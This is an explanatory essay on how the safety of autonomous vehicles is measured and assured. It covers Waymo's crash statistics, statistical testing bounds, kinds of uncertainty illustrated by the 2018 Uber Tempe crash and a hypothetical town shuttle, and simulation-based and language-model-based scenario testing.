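Over the distance Waymo's cars drove, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had about three. Chance cannot explain a gap this large. Even if the human benchmark were twice the true rate, the expected number would be 29, and a count of three would be extremely unlikely. Errors in the comparison are a likelier problem. For instance, Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category when it can't get the police report in time, so the count of three could rise a little.

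Waymo compiled these figures itself. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an outside study of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Companies had to report very minor bumps to the federal government, whereas people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that a reasonable person would have done so in 22% of the 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from all companies.

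Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The study depends on the researchers' judgement and on Waymo's own mileage figures, but its overall result is in the same direction as the company's analysis.

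The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's cars did not use freeways in those years, and they often drove empty, so a crash had fewer people to injure. The empty seats probably don't account for much of the difference. Waymo notes that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag figures show the same improvement as its injury figures.

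The mileage now settles the question for injuries, at least for one company's cars on city streets, but not for the industry, because no other operator publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In the Arizona crash, according to *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, a motorcyclist ran into the back of the Waymo, fell into the road, and died after another car hit them.

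The San Francisco and Arizona crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles, and each killed one person. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would see two deaths or fewer about 43% of the time, so the lower count could be chance. The national rate is also only a rough comparison. It includes freeways and country roads, and it spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle in the crash, while Waymo's rate sets the whole death against Waymo's miles alone, which makes Waymo look worse.

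By that standard, three deaths would raise the requirement to about 710 million miles. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would reach that total in a little over two years if nobody else died in a crash with one of its cars. That is much sooner than the centuries Kalra and Paddock calculated, though the company would still be far from *estimating* its death rate with any precision.

### A large fleet gathers miles quickly, but only after release

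Some engineers think the RAND figures were misleading from the start. On a mailing list in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" and asked why there should be only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough for mass use to begin, whereas Jones's fleet could exist only after someone had allowed mass use. He compared this with aviation, where the US regulator can see from accident statistics that most large airliners have been very safe. At certification, though, it must decide whether a particular new type will be one of them or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers find the fault.

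I think both points hold. Evidence on deaths can only come from a fleet already carrying the public, so the people who ride in and walk around the first cars bear a risk that later users don't. Strigini mentions another RAND report that recommended adopting autonomous vehicles early anyway, because waiting for proof would also lead to deaths. Whether to do so depends on who should bear the risk, which more test miles can't settle.

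How the first miles go also matters to the developer. Teoh and colleagues recall that Uber's self-driving programme shut down after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that Cruise's shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

### What the sample has to be like

The 3/p rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions of use. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that testers of autonomous systems can draw such a sample, because the relevant distributions are probably unknown, even without an adversary.

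Their objection is stronger for some systems than for others. Testers can sample conditions of use without knowing their distribution, as a pollster can sample opinions by phoning people at random, but they need access to those conditions. They have that access every day with a taxi that already works in a city, but not with a weapon built for a war that hasn't started or a shuttle that has only run on a closed track.

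Before release, the town could run its shuttle on the real loop with an attendant on board. This comes close to a proper sample of normal service, but passengers and cyclists may behave differently with the attendant watching. A run of 3,000 laps in June and July would not test the shuttle on ice. Similarly, 48 laps on one wet Tuesday provide less evidence than 48 laps spread over a year, because they share the same weather and roadworks.

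Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into the rate for another, even for operating systems, which are much more reliable at some sites than at others. Waymo had this problem on freeways. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles, nearly all on ordinary streets, when the company paused freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how the cars handled construction sites. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California later banned the taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and that Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere.

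The system also has to stay the same throughout the test. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software and hardware. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for a statistical comparison, and that recent miles dominate anyway because the fleet has grown. It relies on a separate review of each new release before it goes into service. This is reasonable, but the crash figures are then an average over versions, many of which no longer exist, and confidence in the newest version depends partly on the review.

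Finally, the bound assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d of failures, then n laps without a recorded failure show only that the rate is below 3/(dn). If they miss half the failures, for example, 3,000 laps without a recorded failure show that the rate is below one in 500, not one in 1,000. Hard braking is one failure that would go unrecorded if the test checked only for collisions.

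Changes in what people record can also look like changes in safety. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Better driving may explain some of the drop, but in June 2025 the US government also stopped requiring companies to report many of the most trivial incidents. IIHS estimates that human drivers fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this but not its serious-injury benchmark, and the missing correction, if anything, makes human drivers look safer than they are.

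### Estimating the chance of something new

A random sample can also tell engineers something about scenarios they have never seen. Alan Turing worked out the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next event will be of a new type is

N₁ / N,

where N is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once.

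Suppose the control room logs 1,000 unusual events involving the shuttle, and the staff sort them by type. Double-parked vans come up hundreds of times and stray dogs a few dozen. Twelve types come up only once, including the mirror, a loose pony and a collapsed market awning. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. If the shuttle has 20 unusual events a day, the staff should expect a new type about every four days.

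This works because removing an event from the log leaves its type missing from the other 999 only if no other event has that type. That is true of 12 of the 1,000 events, so each of those 12 would have been a new type to someone who had seen all the others. The next event should be a new type about as often.

Repeating the estimate as the log grows gives a sense of how quickly surprises are becoming rarer. If the log reached 10,000 events and 80 types had occurred only once, the estimated chance of a surprise would be 0.8%. Ten times as much experience would have cut that chance by only a third, which suggests a long tail of rare events that no practical amount of driving will exhaust.

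The estimate depends on how finely the staff sort the events, because separating white vans from blue ones would create more types that occur once. With only twelve such types, it could easily be wrong by a third or more. It also doesn't show what the new events will be or how much harm they could do. If a cautious engineer assumes that the shuttle will mishandle every new type, 1.2% is a rough ceiling on the share of unusual events it will mishandle because they are new. That ceiling is far too high to establish safety, but coverage scores don't measure the chance of meeting a new type at all.

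### Adding evidence from before the test

The 3/p rule uses only the results of the test driving. But developers know a good deal about a shuttle before its first lap, from analysing the design, testing the parts and running simulations. Strigini calls it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the claims they could already make, and he and his colleagues have reworked the RAND problem this way.

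Bayesian statistics is the natural tool for estimating a failure rate from passed tests. It starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and updates it as evidence comes in. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, the prior is equivalent to b hours of failure-free running. After t₀ further hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another b + t₀ hours without one. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must therefore start with a prior equivalent to 999,000 hours. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior.

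A prior chosen for convenience can make the result too optimistic. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by asking the engineers for much less than a full prior. They might say only that, from earlier work, they are 90% confident the shuttle fails on no more than one lap in 10,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. Any other prior that fits would leave the engineers at least as confident.

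Suppose the town wants to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000. The worst case has a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is a hair above one in 1,000. After n laps without a failure, the odds in favour of the better shuttle are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9999 / 0.999)^n.

The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which takes about 830 laps. The 3/p rule required 3,000 laps, so the earlier work saved about six weeks of driving.

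The saving in laps depends entirely on the strength of that earlier work. Suppose the engineers were only 90% confident that the failure rate met the town's target of one in 1,000. In the worst case, the true rate would be either right at the target or just above it. Driving could hardly tell these two possibilities apart, so no number of clean laps would raise the guaranteed confidence above 90%.

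A developer might justify the 90% by pointing to its record on past projects. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its reliability target on all n of the projects that have used it. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, the chance that the next project will also meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. Even that figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. For a company building its first driverless shuttle, n is zero and the formula gives 50%. With a 50% prior, the shuttle would need about 3,270 clean laps, slightly more than if the engineers had claimed no earlier evidence.

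## Kinds of uncertainty and the four ways of handling them

After a few thousand laps without a failure, the town can roughly estimate how often its shuttle fails, but it can't predict on which lap the next failure will come. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty. If all the laps took place in summer, the town also doesn't know how the shuttle handles ice, which is epistemic uncertainty. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that the engineers haven't thought of everything, and no number of laps can rule it out. A measure that works against one kind of uncertainty may do nothing about another.

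### Two planets and a third

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, explain the three kinds of uncertainty with an imaginary universe that contains only two planets. An observer could use Newton's laws and the planets' starting positions and speeds to calculate where each planet will be at any later time. She could instead ignore the physics, record the positions repeatedly, and work out how likely each planet is to be in a given region.

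*Aleatory uncertainty* is the randomness that remains within a given probabilistic model. The observer might know from her statistics that a planet spends 10% of its time in some region, but she can't tell from them whether it is there now, and more statistics of the same sort won't help. The shuttle's engineers face this kind of uncertainty about when a child will step off the kerb.

*Epistemic uncertainty* is a gap in knowledge that we know about. Real planets are lumpy, so a calculation that treats them as points gives slightly wrong orbits. An observer who knows this can measure how the mass is distributed and recalculate. The statistical model has such gaps too, because a limited number of sightings gives only an estimate of the 10%, and each new sighting improves it.

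*Ontological uncertainty* is ignorance of something relevant that the model leaves out, often called an unknown unknown. Suppose there is an unnoticed third planet. Both models work until it comes close enough to pull the other two off course. Better measurements of the two known planets would not fix the models. The observer has to rebuild them to include the third planet, which she had no reason to do before the orbits changed.

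Gansch and Adee admit that the line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that a model with epistemic gaps is inaccurate, while one with ontological gaps is incorrect, and that the observer can tell them apart by how surprised she is. One of their examples shows how easily an uncertainty changes from one kind to the other. A camera system sorts objects into cars and pedestrians. Its engineers suspect that it will also encounter other things, so they add an "unknown" category to their analysis and assume that 10% of the objects it encounters will fall into it. With the figures Gansch and Adee made up for this example, unknown objects are nearly two-thirds of what the camera overlooks.

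They present the 10% as the ontological uncertainty in the analysis. But by their own definition this gap is epistemic, because an engineer who has written down a 10% chance of "something else" already knows that some knowledge is missing. The remaining ontological uncertainty is about what that "something else" includes, and perhaps whether 10% is roughly right.

### Chance in one model, ignorance in another

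The planet example also shows that randomness can come from the model rather than the world. The same orbits are random in the observer's statistics but predictable with Newton's laws. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) therefore defines an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. Under this definition, an aleatory uncertainty becomes epistemic when the modeller finds a way to reduce it, even if nothing in the world has changed.

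A coin toss is conventionally treated as random, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than by guessing. An engineer who knows only how often children step off the kerb has to treat each case as random, while software that detects a football rolling into the road has some warning that a child may follow. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) classes the uncertainty from changeable weather as aleatory, but as epistemic if developers have modelled the weather badly or tested too little in it.

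This objection is largely right. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts it for many practical sources of uncertainty but makes an exception for fundamental physics, where the theory contains randomness that no richer model would remove. That exception affects almost nothing on the shuttle's loop. Researchers also disagree about what to call the uncertainty that a better model could remove. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes one school that calls all the uncertainty remaining within a chosen class of models aleatory, and another that does not count as aleatory whatever a better class of models would remove.

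PNNL, a US government research laboratory, reports the practical reply that an ambiguous label doesn't matter unless it affects the decision. For the shuttle, it sometimes does. If the town thinks the arrival of fog is uncertain purely because of chance, it will only prepare for fog, but if it attributes the uncertainty to ignorance, it may also pay for a better forecast.

The two kinds often occur together. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building. Engineers treat the wind as random but estimate its statistics from past records, so those estimates are also uncertain and improve as the records grow. Similarly, chance determines which of the shuttle's laps will fail, and the engineers don't know the exact failure rate.

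Missing knowledge isn't always easy to obtain, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) criticises the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data removes. Whether data will remove it depends on which data are available. A hundred thousand summer laps would not show the engineers how the shuttle brakes on ice, but a morning of tests on a frozen skid pan might.

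### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 45 mph struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from a goal it assigned to that type of object. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a marked crossing, because its design did not account for jaywalking. It could still predict a pedestrian's path from their past movements, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian.

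The car's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over about the next four seconds, the software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before labelling her a bicycle and then an unknown object again. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movements, so it treated her as either stationary or travelling along the next lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

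That was too late, because the software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could build up to that at no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits a car needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it has to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. Uber had also programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent stops. Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel to deal with real emergencies, but she was streaming a video on her phone. The car was still doing 39 mph when it hit the woman.

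The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The software gap was therefore only one of several failures.

The woman's path across the road was an unknown unknown for the software but not for the company. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, the operators had occasionally met people crossing outside marked crossings, and their training covered jaywalkers. Gansch and Adee distinguish the knowledge in people's heads from the knowledge in an organisation's documents and designs. In Tempe, Uber's staff had the knowledge, but nobody had put it into the design. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, the software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point,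 and it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object.

How to resolve an unknown depends on who doesn't know it. Nobody knows about an undiscovered planet, so finding it takes new observations. Jaywalkers may be missing only from a self-driving car's software, and then the easiest remedy is to ask people who drive the route.

### Reduce, bound, monitor, design around

Engineers can respond to an uncertainty in four ways, and they can use more than one at a time.

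People *reduce* uncertainty by gathering evidence that rules out some of the possible answers. Whether this is possible depends on what evidence they can get and how long they can wait for it. Testing could in principle settle whether aircraft software fails less than once in a billion hours, but not within anyone's lifetime.

They *bound* it if they can limit its size or its effect. A long run of clean laps limits the size of the uncertainty about the failure rate, and also reduces it. A speed limit bounds the effect. The shuttle needs 8 metres to stop from 25 km/h, but would need only 1.3 metres from 10 km/h with the same braking force. The engineers still don't know when a child will run out, but they know how far the shuttle will travel at most once it brakes. A limit helps only against the dangers it addresses. Uber kept its cars in Tempe to mapped routes and out of heavy rain and snow,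 but let them drive at full speed in the dark.

They *monitor* it if they can detect its onset in time to act. The warning has to arrive earlier than

time to recognise the problem + time to respond

before the harm. Detection alone isn't enough, as Tempe shows. The sensors picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it, but the software recognised the danger with only 1.2 seconds left.

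*Designing around* an uncertainty means making the outcome tolerable whichever way things turn out. With two independent brake circuits, for example, nobody has to predict which one will fail. Uber had switched off a safeguard of this sort, the Volvo's own emergency braking, in case the Volvo's radar interfered with Uber's. The British test centre Thatcham Research later recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

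*Residual uncertainty* is what is still unknown about the system's behaviour after all the planned measures have been taken. It includes what the measures miss and the chance that the measures themselves fail, as when a monitor raises no alarm or an operator is looking at a phone.

### How other schemes divide the same ground

Gansch and Adee also use four headings, adapted from a classification of computer faults by Jean-Claude Laprie and others. *Prevention* keeps uncertainty out through simple designs and a restricted operating domain. *Removal* finds and eliminates it through analysis during development and observation of vehicles in use. *Tolerance* lets the system cope with it, for example through sensors with overlapping views or components that estimate the uncertainty of their own outputs. *Forecasting* estimates how much uncertainty is left.

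Only removal closely matches one of the four responses, because it mostly means reducing uncertainty. It includes observing vehicles in use, which sounds like monitoring but is meant to improve the next version rather than make the current journey safer. Prevention includes bounding, such as restricting the domain, but it also includes simplifying the design, which leaves less to be uncertain about. Tolerance combines designing around uncertainty with monitoring. Forecasting matches none of the four, because an estimate doesn't change how the shuttle behaves, although the town needs one to decide whether to put the shuttle into service.

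Gansch and Adee are less clear about which of these works against unknown unknowns. They say that a system needs tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios, but also that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. They prefer removal during use, but this starts only after the first encounter, and the system has to get through that encounter without harming anyone. Some kinds of tolerance may help there. For example, a shuttle can stop for any solid object in its lane without identifying it.

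Other sources list different remedies. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports an earlier classification whose remedies are margins, redundancy, generality and upgradability. Margins and redundancy are ways of designing around the uncertainty, but upgradability only makes later repairs easier. Among the 186 studies that Khan and colleagues surveyed, the main remedies were monitoring in operation, robust or adaptive control, and probabilistic reasoning.

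Car makers use a different kind of scheme, which sorts scenarios instead of remedies. It comes from a standard on the *safety of the intended functionality*, which deals with harm from a vehicle in which nothing is broken. A camera that works to specification but mistakes a road sign for a car falls under it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the grid in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019):

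| | Safe scenarios | Unsafe scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: keep or enlarge | Area 2: shrink by improving the vehicle or restricting its use |
| Unknown | Area 4: not used | Area 3: shrink, with acceptable effort, by finding the scenarios |

When engineers find a dangerous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and when they have dealt with it, it moves to area 1. Jaywalkers in Tempe belonged in area 2, because Uber knew about them but had not made its software handle them safely. ISO (2022) replaced the 2019 document with the full standard, ISO 21448, which covers every level of driving automation, adds a part on the period after release, and replaces "unsafe" with "hazardous". ISO began work on a draft of the next edition in July 2026.

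The grid only partly matches the four responses. Moving a scenario from area 3 to area 2 corresponds to reducing uncertainty, but moving it from area 2 to area 1 can correspond to bounding, monitoring or designing around, since any of these can make a known scenario safe. A design that tolerates the unforeseen can also make a scenario safe before anybody has found it. If such a design makes the shuttle stop for a loose pony that its engineers never considered, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 4, which the 2019 document includes only for completeness. The document recommends measures like this, such as a separate braking system that still reacts when the main software ignores a skateboarder, but it describes the result as growth in area 1.

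Area 3 is also hard to measure. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) interprets the standard as requiring statistical tests to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low, and such tests are subject to the 3/p rule. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard presumes developers can write complete enough specifications before release. In an open town, developers can't be sure their specifications are complete enough.

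### Six uncertainties of the shuttle

| What the engineers don't know | Kind | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the pedestrian detector misses people in wheelchairs | Epistemic | Reduce: record more wheelchair users and count the misses |
| When a child will run out near the school | Aleatory | Bound: drive past the school at 10 km/h |
| When thick fog will come down | Aleatory | Monitor: measure visibility and wait at the next stop when it drops |
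| Which sensor will fail, and when | Aleatory | Design around: make sure the remaining sensors are enough for a safe stop |
| When the radio link to the control room will drop | Aleatory | Monitor and design around: check the link every second and pull over without it |
| In which situation that nobody has listed a stop will do harm | Ontological | None |

The entries in the second column depend on the engineers' models, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen would expect. If a sensor shows signs of wear before it fails, for example, some of the uncertainty in the fourth row would count as missing knowledge instead of chance. The responses can stay the same when the label changes.

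The radio link fits two headings because the check and the stop depend on each other. Without the check, the shuttle would not detect that it had lost contact, and without a safe way to pull over, detecting the loss would not help. Many monitors work this way, detecting a problem so that a fallback designed beforehand can make the outcome tolerable.

The last row is harder because the shuttle responds to almost everything else by stopping, and sometimes that will be wrong. Stopping across the hospital's ambulance entrance could cause a patient's death, but the engineers have thought of that, so they can mark the entrance as a place where the shuttle must not stop. The row covers the situations they haven't thought of. They can't gather evidence about a situation they can't name, and a speed limit doesn't help when the harm comes from standing still. A monitor may not detect anything unusual,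 and the fallback is to stop, which causes the harm.

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) describes failures of this sort in military autonomous systems as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Engineers can still forecast how often something new will turn up by applying the Good–Turing estimate to the control room's log, but they cannot forecast how often a stop will then do harm.

Nolte and colleagues argue that developers can lower the risk from an open world but never remove it, so they have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers also have to keep monitoring the vehicles in service and, in severe cases, take the whole fleet off the road until they have dealt with the problem.

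## Reducing uncertainty by better tests and field data

Engineers learn almost nothing from most of the shuttle's test laps, because they already know it will pass the school without trouble on a dry afternoon when the pavement is empty. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, gives the example of one car following another. At most distances and speeds, the car behind would not crash even if the car in front braked suddenly. A collision would happen only near the edge of safe operation. Testers who draw their cases at random from normal driving may spend nearly all their budget on the safe ones. The Department of Defense adds that cases in which testers already know the system will fail are just as uninformative.

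Engineers can get more from each test by concentrating on the cases whose result they can't predict.

### Searching for failures

The simplest search finds the shortest distance at which the shuttle can stop in time. Engineers pull the child-sized dummy into the shuttle's lane at 8 metres, where a collision is certain because the shuttle needs that distance just to brake, and at 40 metres, where it stops easily. Then they try the midpoint, 24 metres. If the shuttle stops in time, they try 16 next, and if it doesn't, they try 32. Each run halves the range that contains the boundary, so five runs locate it to within a metre, while testing at every metre would take 31. They can repeat the search at dusk, in rain, or with the dummy in a pale coat. If the boundary moves from 13 metres in good light to 26 metres against a low sun, they have found a weakness in the pedestrian detector.

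Halving the range works only if all the failures lie on one side of the boundary. Five of the eight autopilots that Li and colleagues tested did not meet this condition, because they failed an easier case after passing a harder one. Distance is also only one feature of a scenario, and traffic has many that change from moment to moment.

Software can search this larger space by learning to cause crashes. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a paper in *Nature*, trained simulated traffic to do this on a three-lane highway:

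1. The vehicle under test drives 400 metres among other simulated cars.
2. Ten times a second, a neural network chooses an action for each of the eight nearest cars. A car can change lane to the left or right, or take one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration.
3. The network scores 20 points if the vehicle under test crashes during the run, and nothing otherwise.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the network to make the choices that led to high scores more likely, and the next run begins.

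The search failed in this form because crashes were so rare that nearly every run scored zero, leaving the network almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues then kept only the data from critical moments, when a crash was possible within about a second. This removed 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of the time steps. With the remaining data, the network learned to produce crashes regularly. In one, a car cut in ahead of the vehicle under test while another changed lanes behind it and a third accelerated, boxing it in.

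Real drivers seldom cooperate like that. Some of the crashes such a search finds will be unavoidable, like the 151 simulated accidents in which the surrounding traffic was at fault, so engineers have to check whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash before they blame the vehicle. The search also doesn't show how often a failure would occur on a real road, because the network causes crashes as often as it can.

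### Making rare events frequent

*Importance sampling* gets round the last of these problems. Testers make dangerous events much more common in the simulator than they are in life, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of simulated runs and xᵢ is the scenario in run i. The term f(xᵢ) is 1 if that run ended in failure and 0 if it didn't. The probability of the scenario in real use is p(xᵢ), and its probability in the simulator is q(xᵢ).

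Suppose a child runs out in front of the shuttle on one in 1,000 trips past the school, and the shuttle hits one in 100 of these children. The shuttle then hits a child on one in 100,000 trips. Testers who simulated ordinary trips would need about 10 million to see 100 collisions, roughly the number needed to estimate the rate to within 20%.

If they make a child run out on half of the simulated trips instead, 20,000 trips include about 10,000 children and 100 collisions. The raw collision rate is one in 200, which is far too high. But each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

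100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. The testers get the same answer with a 500th of the trips.

For this estimate to be accurate, the testers must know p. If they assume that children run out on one trip in 1,000 and the true figure is one in 500, the estimate is half the true rate. The simulator must also give some chance to every scenario in which the shuttle can fail. If it never includes a mirror, the estimate leaves out every collision that a mirror would cause, and weighting the results cannot correct for the omission.

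Finally, the testers have to guess roughly where the failures are. In the example, a trip without a running child has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If the shuttle hit somebody on one of those trips, that collision would add as much to the estimate as 999 collisions with running children. The estimate would be too low until such a collision happened, and it would jump each time one did.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) had already used rare-event simulation to estimate the probability of dangerous events. Feng and colleagues extended importance sampling to longer drives in heavier traffic. In their test environment, most of the cars behave like those in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one car attempt a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability it has learned. The weight of a whole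 run is the product of the ratios p/q for the choices at each step, where p is the probability of the choice in normal traffic and q is its probability in the test environment.

In this environment, the vehicle crashed in 0.32% of runs on a simulated two-lane highway, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the crash rate matched the rate in ordinary traffic, as did the mix of crash types and impact speeds. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For 25-kilometre drives, the speed-up was about 940 times.

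A real car running the Autoware autopilot then drove on two test tracks, while the cars around it existed only in a simulator. The estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. With ordinary traffic, it would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

These speed-ups apply only to uncertainty that the simulator represents. Feng and colleagues varied the movement of other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather, temporary roadworks and road signs for later. Their benchmark was a traffic model built from recorded driving, so the agreement shows that the faster method gives the same answer as a long simulation. How accurate that answer is for a real road depends on the traffic model. The other cars weren't physically on the track, so the tests also showed little about how well the car's sensors would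 detect them.

### Scenarios written by language models

Researchers have since turned to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because they have learned something about the world from text and can propose situations that nobody entered in a table. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) reviews several such systems. One turns a written description of a vehicle's operating domain into scenarios for a driving simulator, though people may have to make small corrections. Another searches records of past failures for patterns and retrieves similar scenarios from a database.

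Their own system ran on a laptop and tested a simulated robot that had learned to visit numbered tiles around a circular room, in order, without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote four room layouts at a time, a different model criticised them against the written requirements, and the first model revised them. The simulator then ran the robot through each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, hit obstacles more than 24 times in total, or reached less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the system prompted the first model for similar layouts. Otherwise it gave the model a list of recent layouts and prompted it for something different.

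Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts from this loop with 512 from each of two random generators, using 25,600 runs per method. The robot succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of the runs in the two sets of random layouts, and it succeeded less often and collided more in the layouts from the language models. Two of the three worst layouts had dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point, which suggests a common cause. In one of them, the robot hit obstacles 144 times in 50 runs.

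Part of this advantage may come from making the rooms more crowded. The language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. The robot had practised with only five movable obstacles. Hodge and colleagues didn't include a random generator that always placed the maximum number, which would have been a harder comparison. Unexpectedly, the typical run ended with a higher score in the generated layouts than in the random ones, perhaps because the loop sometimes revised a hard layout into an easy one. They want to investigate this further.

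The generated layouts covered less of the room than the random ones, as Hodge and colleagues expected, and they recommend using both methods. The language models don't choose scenarios with known probabilities, so the shuttle's engineers have no q for the importance-sampling formula. They can use the generated scenarios to find failures but not to calculate a failure rate.

Other recent work describes what such systems should do but provides few measurements. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) sets out an early design for testing drones. For example, if a drone loses sight of a missing person near dense foliage, in gusts and with a poor satellite signal, a language model analyzes the records and proposes variations to test, such as stronger gusts or an earlier loss of signal. Developers interviewed for the paper thought this kind of automation could cut testing effort by 50%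 to 80%, but the paper doesn't measure the saving.

Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, warn that language models can generate scenarios with unrealistic relations between objects or impossible conditions, so people often have to check them. Large numbers of scenarios are now easy to produce, and they see the main difficulty as covering the parts of the scenario space that matter for safety. A language model might well have listed two people carrying a mirror as a scenario, and the engineers would only have had to read the list to find it, though such a list can have gaps too.

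### Many cheap simulations, then a few realistic tests

The methods so far depend mostly on simulators, which can cover more situations than realistic tests but are less accurate. The Department of Defense's guidebook therefore combines the two in a cycle.

For the shuttle, the cycle would begin with a small part of the system, such as the pedestrian detector and its camera. Engineers run the detector on a million artificial street scenes. Suppose it finds nearly everybody in daylight, almost nobody in thick fog, and only some people when the sun is low or the road is wet at dusk. The engineers can now predict the daylight and fog results, so they set those scenes aside and recreate the uncertain conditions on a test track with a real camera and dummies.

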